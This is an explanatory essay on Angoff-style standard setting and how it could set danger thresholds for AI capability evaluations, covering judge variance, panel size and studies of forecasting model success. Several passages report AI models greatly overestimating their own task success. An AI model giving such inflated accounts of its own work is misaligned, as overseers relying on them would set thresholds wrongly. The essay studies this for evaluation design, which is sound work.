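Burr and colleagues think the Angoff question is the wrong one, first because it is circular. If a minimally competent candidate is one who only just meets the standard, and the standard is whatever that candidate achieves, each definition depends on the other. The wording also varies between exams. Judges have had to imagine people who are "minimally competent", "borderline" or "just safe", and these may not be the same people.

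Their deeper objection is that an exam should establish what all candidates *should* know, whereas Angoff judges estimate what a weak subgroup *would* know. A hard item therefore lowers the pass mark even if the knowledge is vital. They later argued that nobody would set the standard for resuscitating a patient by how difficult a borderline student finds it.

*Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of an alternative method. Judges rate the content of each item from 1 to 3 on how much other knowledge builds on it, how often students will need it in the next stage of study, and how serious the consequences of getting it wrong would be. The method adds the three ratings and converts the sum to a percentage, with a correction because the scale has no zero.

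Two panels, of 7 and 8 teachers, set pass marks by both methods for two 100-item tests of first-year medical knowledge. The trial used a cross-over design, with three weeks between exercises, so that familiarity with the questions would not favour one method. These were the pass marks before any discussion:

| | Angoff | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1, panel of 7 | 44.6% | 58.8% |
| Test 1, panel of 8 | 38.4% | 46.1% |
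| Test 2, panel of 7 | 40.2% | 61.8% |
| Test 2, panel of 8 | 39.2% | 47.0% |

The importance method gave the higher pass mark every time, by about 12 percentage points on average. The item ratings from the two methods had no significant correlation, so the judges were answering a different question. They took about 27 minutes less with the importance method and were slightly more confident (2.02 against 1.92 on a three-point scale). All of them preferred its philosophy, but they were also all co-authors of the paper, so their preference is poor evidence.

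The pass marks in the table count against the new method, because the two panels disagreed more when they used it. Their Angoff pass marks differed by 6 points on the first test and 1 on the second, while their importance pass marks differed by 13 and 15. Under the importance method, a student who scored 55% on either test would pass with one panel's mark and fail with the other's. Agreement on single items was about equally low for both methods.

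The Angoff question is also worth keeping because the same standard requires a lower pass mark on a harder test. Suppose examiners make a test's wording more confusing without changing its content. A doctor who is just safe to practise will now score lower, although the knowledge is as important as before. Under the importance method, the pass mark would stay the same and she would fail. Burr and colleagues recognise that their higher pass marks may increase failures, and suggest an additional check on the failure rate as a temporary safeguard, which would make the standard depend partly on candidates' performance again.

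The definitions they quote are open to the criticism of circularity, but a board can avoid it by describing the borderline candidate without mentioning the test. Two such descriptions are "can fill common prescriptions safely without supervision" and "gives an amateur significant help in making a weapon".

The case for Angoff's question is even stronger for AI models. A medical school can decide what its students should know, but there is no such list for a dangerous model. Whether a model with certain abilities enables an attack is a question of fact, and a task's importance to the attack doesn't determine how often such a model would complete it. Importance ratings would be useful for choosing the tasks. *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests*, a study of Swedish exams for foreign-trained dentists, notes that judges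 can say yes to an item that is irrelevant to competence, and suggests having them rate relevance as well. On a danger panel, rating relevance first would remove the tasks that no attacker needs, so judges wouldn't have to estimate probabilities for them.

### What an AI panel could look at

In these experiments, only showing judges actual test results reliably brought their estimates closer to the items' real difficulty. A panel on dangerous AI would lack the most useful results, those for borderline models, because no developer has a group of models known to be borderline dangerous, or an earlier danger threshold from which to calculate how such models would perform.

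Results from existing models can show which tasks are hard, but not how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Suppose three existing models solve 8, 19 and 31 of 40 tasks, and the judges see which tasks each one solved. A judge who thinks the borderline model's ability lies between that of the second and third models will produce a cut score between 19 and 31. That comparison largely determines the cut score, and the 40 separate estimates add little. The judges should therefore have to defend the comparison openly, with reference to what each model can do for an attacker.

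The false-data experiments also suggest that judges would accept misleading results. Low success rates from a model tested with poor software or a small token budget would make the tasks seem hard, and judges who relied on those rates would set the cut score too low. Physicians could at least compare a strange figure with what they knew of other physicians. Few experts have a comparable sense of which tasks are difficult for an AI model, so judges might accept even an absurd figure.

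The organisers can guard against this by collecting a full set of estimates before anyone sees results, then publishing both rounds. They could also repeat the experiment of Clauser and colleagues on a practice set, by swapping the results of a few tasks and telling the judges afterwards. If the judges adjust their estimates to the swapped results as readily as to the real ones, their second-round ratings on the actual test are mostly a copy of the data, and the developer should not present them as independent expert judgment.

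## How far cut scores vary across judges, items and occasions

A cut score depends partly on which experts are on the panel. If one panel sets a danger threshold at 22 tasks out of 40 and an equally qualified panel would have set it at 27, whether a model that solves 24 counts as dangerous depends on which panel was asked. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the exercise would give the same cut score. A reliable cut score can still be wrong, because judges who share a mistake, as Bejar's test developers did, will probably repeat it.

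American testing standards, which Ricker quotes, call for an estimate of how much a cut score would vary if the organisers replicated the procedure. The estimate depends on whether they use new judges, new tasks, or the same judges and tasks a year later.

### The standard error of a panel's average

Suppose five judges rate 40 tasks, and adding up each judge's estimates gives totals of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26. The panel's cut score is the mean, 22. The squared distances from the mean add up to 40, and dividing by four (one less than the number of judges) gives a variance of 10. The standard deviation, which is roughly how far a single judge lies from the mean, is 3.16.

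The cut score is the average of five judges' totals, so it should vary less than a single judge's total because the judges' differences partly cancel. If the judges are independent random draws from a large pool of qualified experts, the standard error of the cut score is 3.16/√5, or 1.41 marks.

Ricker's review gives the standard error as the standard deviation, without dividing by the square root of the number of judges. In this example, that more than doubles the apparent uncertainty. It also obscures the benefit of a larger panel. With 20 judges who differ as much as these five, the standard deviation would stay near 3.16, but the standard error would fall to 0.71. *Cut-scores revisited*, by Shulruf, Coombes and colleagues, reports both figures for 17 clinical teachers who each suggested a pass mark for a whole exam. The standard deviation was 11.4 percentage points and the standard error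 was 2.8, which is 11.4 divided by √17.

Five judges also give only a rough idea of how much experts differ. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the standard error by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 to get a 95% interval. Here the interval runs from 18.1 to 25.9, nearly as wide as the range of the judges' totals.

### Where the variation comes from

Classical test theory treats all error as a single lump. Generalizability theory, as Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains, separates the sources. An Angoff exercise has at least five:

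- Judge: some judges expect more of the borderline candidate on every item.
- Item: all the judges rate some items higher than others.
- Judge-by-item: one judge finds a particular item easier than colleagues do, even after allowing for that judge's general strictness.
- Panel: the chair, the training and the discussion move everyone in the room together.
- Occasion: the same people would give different numbers at another time.

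Each source has a variance, written $\sigma^2$. With $G$ panels of $J$ judges, $n$ items and $O$ occasions, the variance of the average rating is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{occasion}^2}{O}+\frac{\sigma_{panel}^2}{G}+\frac{\sigma_{judge}^2}{GJ}+\frac{\sigma_{item}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{judge\times item}^2}{GJn}$$

Multiplying the square root by $n$ gives the standard error in marks. The formula leaves out some finer interactions, such as a judge changing their mind between occasions.

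Adding judges to a panel shrinks the judge term, adding items shrinks the item term, and doing either shrinks the judge-by-item term. Neither reduces the panel and occasion terms, and a developer who holds only one meeting can't estimate them because there is no other meeting to compare it with.

The five totals above would be typical if judges' general strictness had a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points and their disagreements about particular tasks had a standard deviation of 16. Strictness would then contribute 40² × 0.075², or 9.0, to the variance of a judge's total, and the disagreements would contribute 40 × 0.16², or 1.0. The disagreements are larger on each task but mostly cancel over 40 tasks. A panel that wants a more stable total should therefore discuss the description of the borderline model before it discusses individual tasks.

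*A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures* (Brennan and Lockwood, 1980) used generalizability theory to estimate how much each method's cut scores would vary. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise, then assume the candidate guesses at random among the rest. On a question with four options, the only possible ratings are 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. Brennan and Lockwood thought this restricted scale might be a serious reason to doubt the method in some settings.

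### When the tasks change

The item term is the hardest to interpret. Differences between tasks can't make a second panel's cut score differ from the first panel's if both rate the same 40 tasks. If the developer writes 40 new tasks and they are harder, the cut score should fall, and a drop that matches the added difficulty is not an error.

Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019), in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, counted variation between items as error only to the extent that the average ratings didn't follow the items' real difficulties. They estimated this share of the variation in two ways. The results differed somewhat, but under both it was wrong to ignore the item term.

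A classification depends on the gap between a candidate's score and the cut score. Ricker reports that Brennan and Lockwood assumed the errors in these two scores were uncorrelated, and that Kane and Wilson objected in 1984 that both scores come from the same items. A hard set of items lowers the candidate's score, and it also lowers the cut score if the judges notice that the items are hard, so the two changes partly cancel. If the judges mistake hard items for easy ones, the cut score rises while the candidate's score falls, so the changes add up.

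Suppose the real success rates of borderline models have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between tasks, the panel's average ratings have one of 12, and the two correlate at 0.6, the value Bramley considers typical. The variance of the gap on one task is

$$0.20^2+0.12^2-2\times0.6\times0.20\times0.12=0.0256$$

so the gap has a standard deviation of 16 points. Over a new suite of 40 tasks, this misplaces the cut score by about 1.0 mark. If the ratings had no relation to real difficulty, the error would be 1.5 marks, and with a correlation of −0.6 it would be 1.8.

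### Discussion and false precision

Dividing by √5 assumes that the judges are independent. MacCann and Stanley argued in 2004 that this assumption fails after the first round, because by then the judges have influenced one another.

Suppose the five judges talk, and each moves halfway towards the panel's average without learning anything new about the tasks. Their totals become 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24. The cut score is still 22, but the standard deviation drops to 1.58 and the calculated standard error to 0.71. Another panel whose first totals averaged 25 would still average 25 after the same kind of discussion. Repeated panels would therefore differ by as much as before, and the true standard error would still be 1.41, twice the calculated figure.

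Ricker reports two replies to MacCann and Stanley. One is that, because judges are trained together, they are not independent even before they rate anything. That is true, but it means the first-round figure may also be too small. The other is that organisers can reduce the dependence by telling judges to use their own judgment after the discussion. This may help a little, but judges can't easily set aside an argument that has just persuaded them.

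A developer should at least publish the standard error from the first round beside the final cut score. The testing standards also require a description of how participants may have influenced one another, according to NCME's *Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025). The only direct way to measure how far final cut scores vary is to run the whole exercise, including discussion, with more than one panel. Several rounds within one meeting can't replace this, because each round starts from the previous round's numbers.

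### Panels that rated the same items again

The evidence on stability over time is encouraging, though Ricker reports it without figures. Plake and Impara wrote in 2001 that panels rating the same items in two separate years gave similar estimates. Plake, Impara and Irwin found in 2000 that ratings were as consistent across years as individual judges' own ratings were within a year, so a year's delay apparently added little variation.

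However, if the researchers measured this agreement by correlation, the cut score could still have changed, because a uniform bias would shift the score without affecting the correlation.

Comparisons of cut scores from separate panels are less reassuring. Shulruf and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Chang in which three panels rated the same items by the same method and set different cut scores. The two Angoff panels of Burr and colleagues differed by 6 percentage points in one comparison and 1 in another, which implies a standard error of about 3 points for a single panel of seven or eight judges. An estimate from two comparisons is crude, but on a suite of 40 tasks that error would be 1.2 marks.

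### How many judges

Recommended sizes for an Angoff panel range from 5 to 30 judges, according to Shulruf and colleagues. They also cite Jaeger, who calculated in 1991 that a panel would need at least 87 randomly chosen judges to have a 95% chance of getting within one test item of the cut score that the full pool of judges would set.

Jaeger's figure of 87 judges follows from the usual formula if judges' totals have a standard deviation of about 4.8 marks, because 1.96 × 4.8/√87 is about 1. With a standard deviation of 3.16, as in the example, the same precision would take 39 judges, and accepting an error of two marks would reduce that to about ten. The recommendations differ so widely mainly because they are based on different acceptable errors, and nobody has established how small the error needs to be.

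Shulruf and colleagues simulated panels of 5 to 80 judges on tests of 5 to 80 items. They gave each judge a random level of accuracy, strictness and influence. They also set the correct cut score themselves, so they could measure how far each panel missed it. On tests of ten or fewer items, adding judges noticeably improved the cut score until the panel had about 30. On longer tests, adding judges beyond 15 to 20 made little difference. The researchers recommend about 15 judges for tests of 80 items or more, and at least 20 for tests of fewer than 15 items. Hurtz and Hertz also found diminishing returns in their 1999 generalizability study of real panels.

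Agreement within a simulated panel was a poor guide to its accuracy, explaining only 5.1% of the variation in how far panels missed the correct score. Sampling theory predicts this, because when judges' totals are normally distributed, the spread within a panel is unrelated to how far its average lies from that of the whole pool. For example, five judges who all happen to be strict can agree closely with one another while their average is far from the pool's.

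In a simulation by Shulruf and colleagues, panels that mixed experts with non-experts did better than panels of either kind alone. This result depends heavily on the assumption, taken from earlier studies, that experts are stricter, which makes an all-expert panel set the mark too high. Shulruf and colleagues say their advice to mix panels doesn't apply to exams where experts are clearly no stricter than others. The simulation also centred the judges' strictness on the correct mark, so a large enough mixed panel was bound to be right on average. It therefore can't represent a profession whose members all overestimate the same thing.

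### Judges who contradict themselves

A judge can be close to the panel's average and still give item ratings that are inconsistent with each other. In 1982 Wim van der Linden proposed a way to detect this with item response theory. The analyst finds the ability level at which a candidate's expected score equals the judge's total. The analyst then uses the item response model to calculate that candidate's chance of success on each item, and compares these chances with the judge's ratings.

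On a three-item test, for example, a total of 1.5 might imply chances of 73%, 50% and 27%. A judge who wrote 30%, 50% and 70% gets the same total but ranks the items in reverse order, so no single candidate could fit those ratings.

Van der Linden summarised the comparison in two numbers. $E$ is the average gap between rating and calculated chance, ignoring its direction. $C$ rescales it as

$$C = 1-\frac{E}{M}$$

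where $M$ is the average of the largest gaps that were possible. A value of 1 means perfect consistency. The judge with the reversed ratings has an $E$ of 0.29 and a $C$ of 0.56.

*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023) applied this to eight clinical teachers who had rated two 90-question tests for final-year medical students. Its model also allows for guessing and for differences in how sharply each question separates strong from weak students. $E$ ranged from 0.10 to 0.16 and $C$ from 0.74 to 0.83. The judges' average ratings correlated with the calculated chances at 0.83 and 0.84. Tavakol and colleagues conclude that the judges were fairly consistent, with room for improvement.

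The printed ratings look less favourable. The most consistent judge on the first test gave 75% to one question and 45% to another. At the ability implied by that judge's total, the chances of a correct answer were 36% and 71%, so the judge ranked the two questions in the wrong order. Across the 20 questions shown for this judge, the ratings differed from these chances by an average of 15 percentage points. Rating every question 60% would have given the same total, an average difference of only 10 points and a $C$ of 0.84.

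So a judge can get a high $C$ without distinguishing between items. In the three-item example, a judge who writes 50% three times gets 0.76. Since Angoff judges tend to bunch their ratings near the middle, a high $C$ is weak evidence of careful judgment unless the analyst also checks that the ratings vary with item difficulty. The high correlations for the panel's averages are better evidence, because they suggest that many of the individual contradictions cancelled out.

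Tavakol and colleagues write that their method lets examiners review the judgments before applying them to a test. But their analysis needed the answers of 358 students to estimate the difficulty of each question. Any check that compares ratings with difficulty, including $E$, $C$ and the harmful part of the item term, is impossible until real results are available.

Other checks need only the judges:

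- The organisers can slip a few tasks in twice, early and late. Ricker worries that a judge's picture of the borderline candidate may drift with fatigue or exposure to the items, and a changed rating for the same task would reveal it.
- They can compare each judge with the average of the others. A large difference may be an error or the panel's best insight, so it is a reason to ask the judge, and never a reason to delete the ratings.
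- They can look for impossible combinations. If copying a file from a second machine requires reaching that machine first, a judge can't give the first task 40% and the second 30%.

The 17 clinical teachers would have failed a check of the last kind. They suggested a pass mark and also named the highest score that would show a student to be clearly incompetent. The pass mark averaged 60.5% and the other score 62.7%, so as a group they would have passed some students they considered clearly incompetent.

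### Five to ten specialists and 20 to 40 tasks

An AI developer might realistically assemble five to ten specialists to rate 20 to 40 tasks. The table uses the invented variances from the earlier examples. The last column adds the error from judges misreading how hard the tasks are, which matters if the developer wants the same standard to hold for a new suite of tasks.

| Judges | Tasks | Standard error, same tasks | Standard error, new tasks |
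|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.7 marks (3.7%) | 1.0 marks (5.2%) |
| 5 | 40 | 1.4 marks (3.5%) | 1.7 marks (4.4%) |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 marks (2.6%) | 0.9 marks (4.4%) |
| 10 | 40 | 1.0 marks (2.5%) | 1.4 marks (3.6%) |
| 20 | 40 | 0.7 marks (1.8%) | 1.2 marks (3.1%) |

When the task suite is fixed, doubling the number of tasks barely makes the cut score more precise, because strict judges are strict on the added tasks too. If the cut score must also hold for a different suite, five judges rating 40 tasks give about the same precision as ten judges rating 20, so the developer can choose whichever costs less.

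These figures leave out panel effects. If panel effects have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the standard error on a fixed suite of 40 tasks is 1.6 marks for a single panel of ten, 1.4 for a panel of twenty, and 1.3 for two separate panels of five. Splitting the ten specialists into two panels therefore reduces the error more than doubling their number, and it also gives the developer an early indication of how much panels differ. However, each group has less expertise to draw on in discussion.

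The formula also assumes that judges are drawn at random, and a panel of specialists fits that assumption poorly. In their paper on the 17 teachers, Shulruf and colleagues argue that differences between judges are not random error in the usual sense, since they may come from expertise and opinions that deserve consideration. Suppose the judges with totals of 18 and 20 are AI engineers and those with 22, 24 and 26 are biologists. A repeat with two engineers and three biologists would have a standard error of only 0.8, because most of the disagreement is between the professions. A repeat with engineers alone would give a cut score near 19, and one with biologists alone near 24. The developer has to decide how much weight to give each profession, and should publish both averages.

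An examiner who expects a lot of the borderline candidate is called strict, because the resulting high pass mark means few people pass. A judge who expects a lot of the borderline dangerous model also raises the cut score, but this makes the threshold more permissive, because fewer models count as dangerous. Experts on an AI panel would have this effect if they shared the strictness that earlier studies found in examiners.

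Cut scores for AI models may be less stable over time than those for licensing exams. The knowledge of a barely competent doctor changes slowly, whereas a striking new model could within a few weeks change every judge's idea of which tasks are easy for AI systems. Such a change is an occasion effect, so a larger panel wouldn't reduce it. The developer could measure it by asking the same judges to rate some of the tasks again after six months, with the threat scenario, software and budget unchanged.

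The model's own score varies too. If its chances of success differ between tasks as in the earlier examples, a model with an expected score of 25 out of 40 would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 marks on a single run. With the cut score fixed at 22, two single runs would classify it the same way only about four times in five. Under the testing standards, examiners should report this kind of consistency. Basing each classification on the average of eight runs would raise it to nearly 100%.

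The cut score is still uncertain. The standard error is 1.6 marks from the panel and 1.0 from the eight runs, so the 3-mark gap between the model's score and the cut score has a standard error of about 1.9. A model exactly at the threshold would appear to be at least 3 marks above it about 5% of the time.

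## Predicting whether an AI model will succeed on a particular item

The judges in the studies so far rated exam questions for human candidates. In a few other experiments, someone forecast the chance that an AI model would succeed on an item, and the researchers compared that forecast with the model's actual result. These forecasts are the closest thing to Angoff judgments about AI that anyone has tested, although they were nearly always about a real model rather than an imagined one.

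### A public game about GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2023), is an online game in which visitors predicted how GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do on 28 questions. For each question, they entered a probability between 0 and 1 that GPT-4 would answer correctly. The questions included the capital of France, an integration by parts, a chess move and a Wordle puzzle.

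The game scores forecasts by log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily. If a forecaster gives the model a probability $p$ of success, the penalty is $-\ln p$ if the model succeeds and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it fails. A forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.69 either way, while a forecast of 90% receives 0.11 if the model succeeds and 2.30 if it fails.

Carlini shows players the average loss of other players on each question, and the results are poor. The mean over the 28 questions is about 1.40, while answering 50% every time would have given a loss of 0.69. Players did better than that on only two questions, the capital of France (0.12) and the integration by parts (0.56). On the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe, their average loss was 2.22.

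A few very confident misses could account for much of this. A player who gives 0.1% to what actually happens loses 6.91 points on that question. If four fifths of the players gave 95% to the right outcome and the other fifth gave it 0.1%, the average loss would be 1.42. Such misses affect an Angoff panel less, because it adds up probabilities rather than their logarithms. A judge who writes 0.1% instead of 10% for a task the model can do lowers their total by about a tenth of a mark but triples their log loss on that task.

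The players were also volunteers, and the questions were probably unusual. Carlini invites readers to send him questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses of GPT-4, and if he chose his own 28 the same way, sensible expectations would often have been wrong. He also warns that the game covers GPT-4 as it was at launch and that current models probably behave very differently. The game shows that people can be confidently wrong about single items, but it is weak evidence of how wrong a panel of specialists would be today.

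### What people infer from one answer

Most people form their view of an AI model from a few answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for the rule people follow in extending those answers to other questions. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from school mathematics to law and moral reasoning.

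For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's second forecast matched their first. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, predicted fairly well which pairs would change a forecast. Its predictions suggest that people change their minds more often after a wrong answer (an average probability of 46%) than after a right one (32%).

A more capable model can do worse under this rule, because people choose which questions to give it. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two models can do all arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Anyone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics. If they then ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong. People ask the weaker model only arithmetic questions, so it makes no mistakes.

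The researchers then scored eight real models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. For a user who relies on a model when its chance of being right seems above 50%, GPT-4 came first, with 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who requires 99%, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. GPT-4 came last at that level, with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first, with 0.392.

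That reversal is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, and the expectations came from BERT rather than from people using these models. Individual failures are more persuasive. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. People who had seen the first answer in each pair became more confident that the model would answer the second question correctly.

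The survey didn't name any model, so respondents had to imagine one from a single answer. An Angoff judge who has only a short description of a borderline model is in a similar position. If the description includes one impressive feat, such as designing a new protein, judges will probably raise their estimates for other biology tasks, whether or not the feat is good evidence of how the model would do on those tasks.

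### Human difficulty as a guide to AI difficulty

People who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones, so it is natural to expect the same of AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether forecasters expect this even when it is wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and the average person solved 67%. The share of people who failed a problem had practically no relation to whether ChatGPT failed it.

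The researchers paid 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's success on such problems and 222 to forecast a randomly chosen person's. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, forecasts fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. So the forecasters relied on how hard people find a problem about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person, but for ChatGPT they should have ignored it. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed a problem that people find easy than after it failed a hard one.

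In a second experiment, participants gave problems to either a person or the AI over 60 rounds and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so it was best to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". A panel's organisers could describe the borderline model by what it can do and avoid phrases like "a graduate-level assistant", which may lead judges to assume it has a human graduate's strengths and weaknesses.

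The tendency may not affect every decision. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people used an AI to make diagrams. Unexpectedly, errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. But the experiment measured whether people kept using the tool, not the probability judgments that Angoff judges have to make.

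Human difficulty is also a better guide to AI difficulty for some tasks than for school mathematics. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a task's difficulty for AI models rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs for it. A judge who gives a model a lower probability of success on a two-day hacking task than on a ten-minute one is therefore probably right about the order, even if the gap between the two probabilities is wrong.

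People can also misjudge how capable an AI model is overall. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how many an AI system or another person would get right. Without feedback, they expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than themselves and another person 0.8 points more. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic. Other participants saw the real score after each set and made most of their adjustment within the first four to six sets. Even after 16 sets, they rated a strong AI about 0.6 points above an equally strong person.

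These errors would move a danger threshold in opposite directions. Judges who expect too much of AI in general will set the cut score too high. Judges who assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI will underestimate the model's chances on specialist tasks and set the cut score too low. Which error is larger may depend on the suite. Feedback quickly corrected the first error in the trivia experiment, but a panel can't get such feedback on a borderline model.

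People may also be worse at predicting AI models than at predicting one another. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average forecasts were substantially more accurate for other people's choices than for an AI's. Those choices reflected preferences and had no right answer, so the result is only weak evidence about how well people predict whether a model will succeed on an item.

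### AI agents that forecast their own success

An AI model could rate thousands of items cheaply, and it might judge AI models better than a person does. The simplest test is to ask a model to predict its own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software that typically need changes in several files. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy did this either before the attempt, when it could read the code but not run it, or afterwards, when it could also see the finished repair.

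The researchers used the AUROC to measure how well the forecasts separated successes from failures. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Real success rate | Average forecast after the repair | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
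| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

A copy of Gemini that could see the finished repair made the 77% forecast, against a real success rate of 22%. Before the attempt, Gemini's average forecast was 99%, so its forecasts could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. All three models' forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better before the models saw the repair than after. With only 100 tasks, those differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the model from how hard the task is.

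The models also made many of the same mistakes. Before the attempts, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. The members of an AI panel could therefore make the same errors as one another, as Bejar's test developers did.

Asking the models to look for faults before forecasting reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered the forecasts for both good and bad repairs. Rescaling that model's original forecasts to fit known results corrected their level much better.

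Other tests of self-forecasting had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from three families estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its chances, although newer Claude models tended to do so less. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, even GPT-5 could not reliably predict which exam questions it would fail.

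More recent and much stronger models are still overconfident. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, and scored the results on test cases the models couldn't see. Each model then read the log of its own run and forecast its score. All fourteen overestimated their scores, by an average of 21 points out of 100. The ranges they gave with 80% confidence contained the real score in only 55% of runs.

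The models' work scored 18 points higher on the cases they had seen than on the hidden ones, but they forecast a difference of only 5.5 points. Their forecasts were still useful for ranking, since using a model's own forecasts to choose among its eight attempts gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. The comparison with an Angoff judgment is limited because the models forecast a score on a continuous scale rather than a chance of success. Cole and colleagues had also rejected tasks on which leading models already did well, which makes disappointing results more likely.

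An AI model can learn to predict its own failures if it is trained on real outcomes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on simulated household, text-adventure and shopping tasks, rewarding it for stating a confidence that matched how each attempt ended. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of the gain came from simple clues, namely the number of steps taken and the length of the output. A formula using only these clues outperformed the trained model in two of the three settings. After Hathidara removed their effect, the model's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81.

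In a live version of the household tasks, the trained model could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. An Angoff judge needs only the first skill. But the model learned this skill from its own results, so it learned to predict its own failures rather than another model's.

If AI judges overestimated a borderline model's success as much as these models overestimate their own, they would set the threshold far too high. On Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks, Gemini's forecasts after the repairs add up to a cut score of 77, but a model exactly as able as Gemini solves 22. Developers who want to use AI models in place of experts for risk estimates would first have to correct for this overestimation.

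### Forecasts calculated from earlier results

A simple record of past results can predict success better than a forecaster that considers each item individually. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) had an AI forecaster estimate how likely an agent was to answer factual questions correctly, with and without a further web search. They measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

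| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The AI forecaster's own probabilities | 0.237 |
| The average success rate on 120 earlier questions | 0.215 |
| The average success rate for each type of question | 0.184 |
| The AI forecaster's probabilities, corrected using the earlier results | 0.180 |

The forecaster did worse than giving every question the same probability. Its forecasts became useful after the correction, but nearly all of the improvement came from knowing how often the agent had solved each type of question. A panel could do something similar by sorting its tasks into types and looking up how existing models perform on each.

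Broad subject areas are too general for predicting whether a model will succeed on a particular item. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks on the same data, and that subject expertise did not explain the variation. A model's good record in biology may therefore be little help in predicting its success on a particular biology task.

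Ge and colleagues predict success on single programming tasks from features of the task. They start from the Rasch model but treat the ability of an AI agent as the sum of a part for the language model, $\theta_m$, and a part for its scaffold, $\theta_s$. With $\beta_j$ for the difficulty of task $j$, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j)}}$$

If a language model's ability and a task's difficulty are both 1, a scaffold with an effect of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of success, and one with an effect of −0.5 gives 38%. The researchers estimate the difficulty of tasks that agents have already attempted from the agents' results. For a new task, they have a language model grade the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. They then estimate its difficulty by putting those grades and a numerical summary of the task's text into a linear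 formula fitted to the earlier tasks.

On new tasks from four familiar benchmarks, these forecasts had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.84. Using each agent's average success rate as the forecast for every task gave 0.66 to 0.73, and a Rasch model already fitted to the results gave 0.92 to 0.95. The method did worse on entirely new benchmarks, with about 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, a set of tasks on making programs faster. Ge and colleagues regard forecasts for new benchmarks as a coarse first estimate, and the same would apply to forecasts for a new suite of dangerous tasks.

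Including the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code usually improved the forecasts. On one benchmark, the AUROC rose from 0.79 with the problem statement alone to 0.85 with everything included. Seeing the answer can mislead human judges, but a statistical formula is fitted to real results, which show how a solution's length and complexity relate to success. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also predicts agents' success from the solution, the code and the problem statement. It uses only features that a program can measure consistently, because a language model's grades can change between runs.

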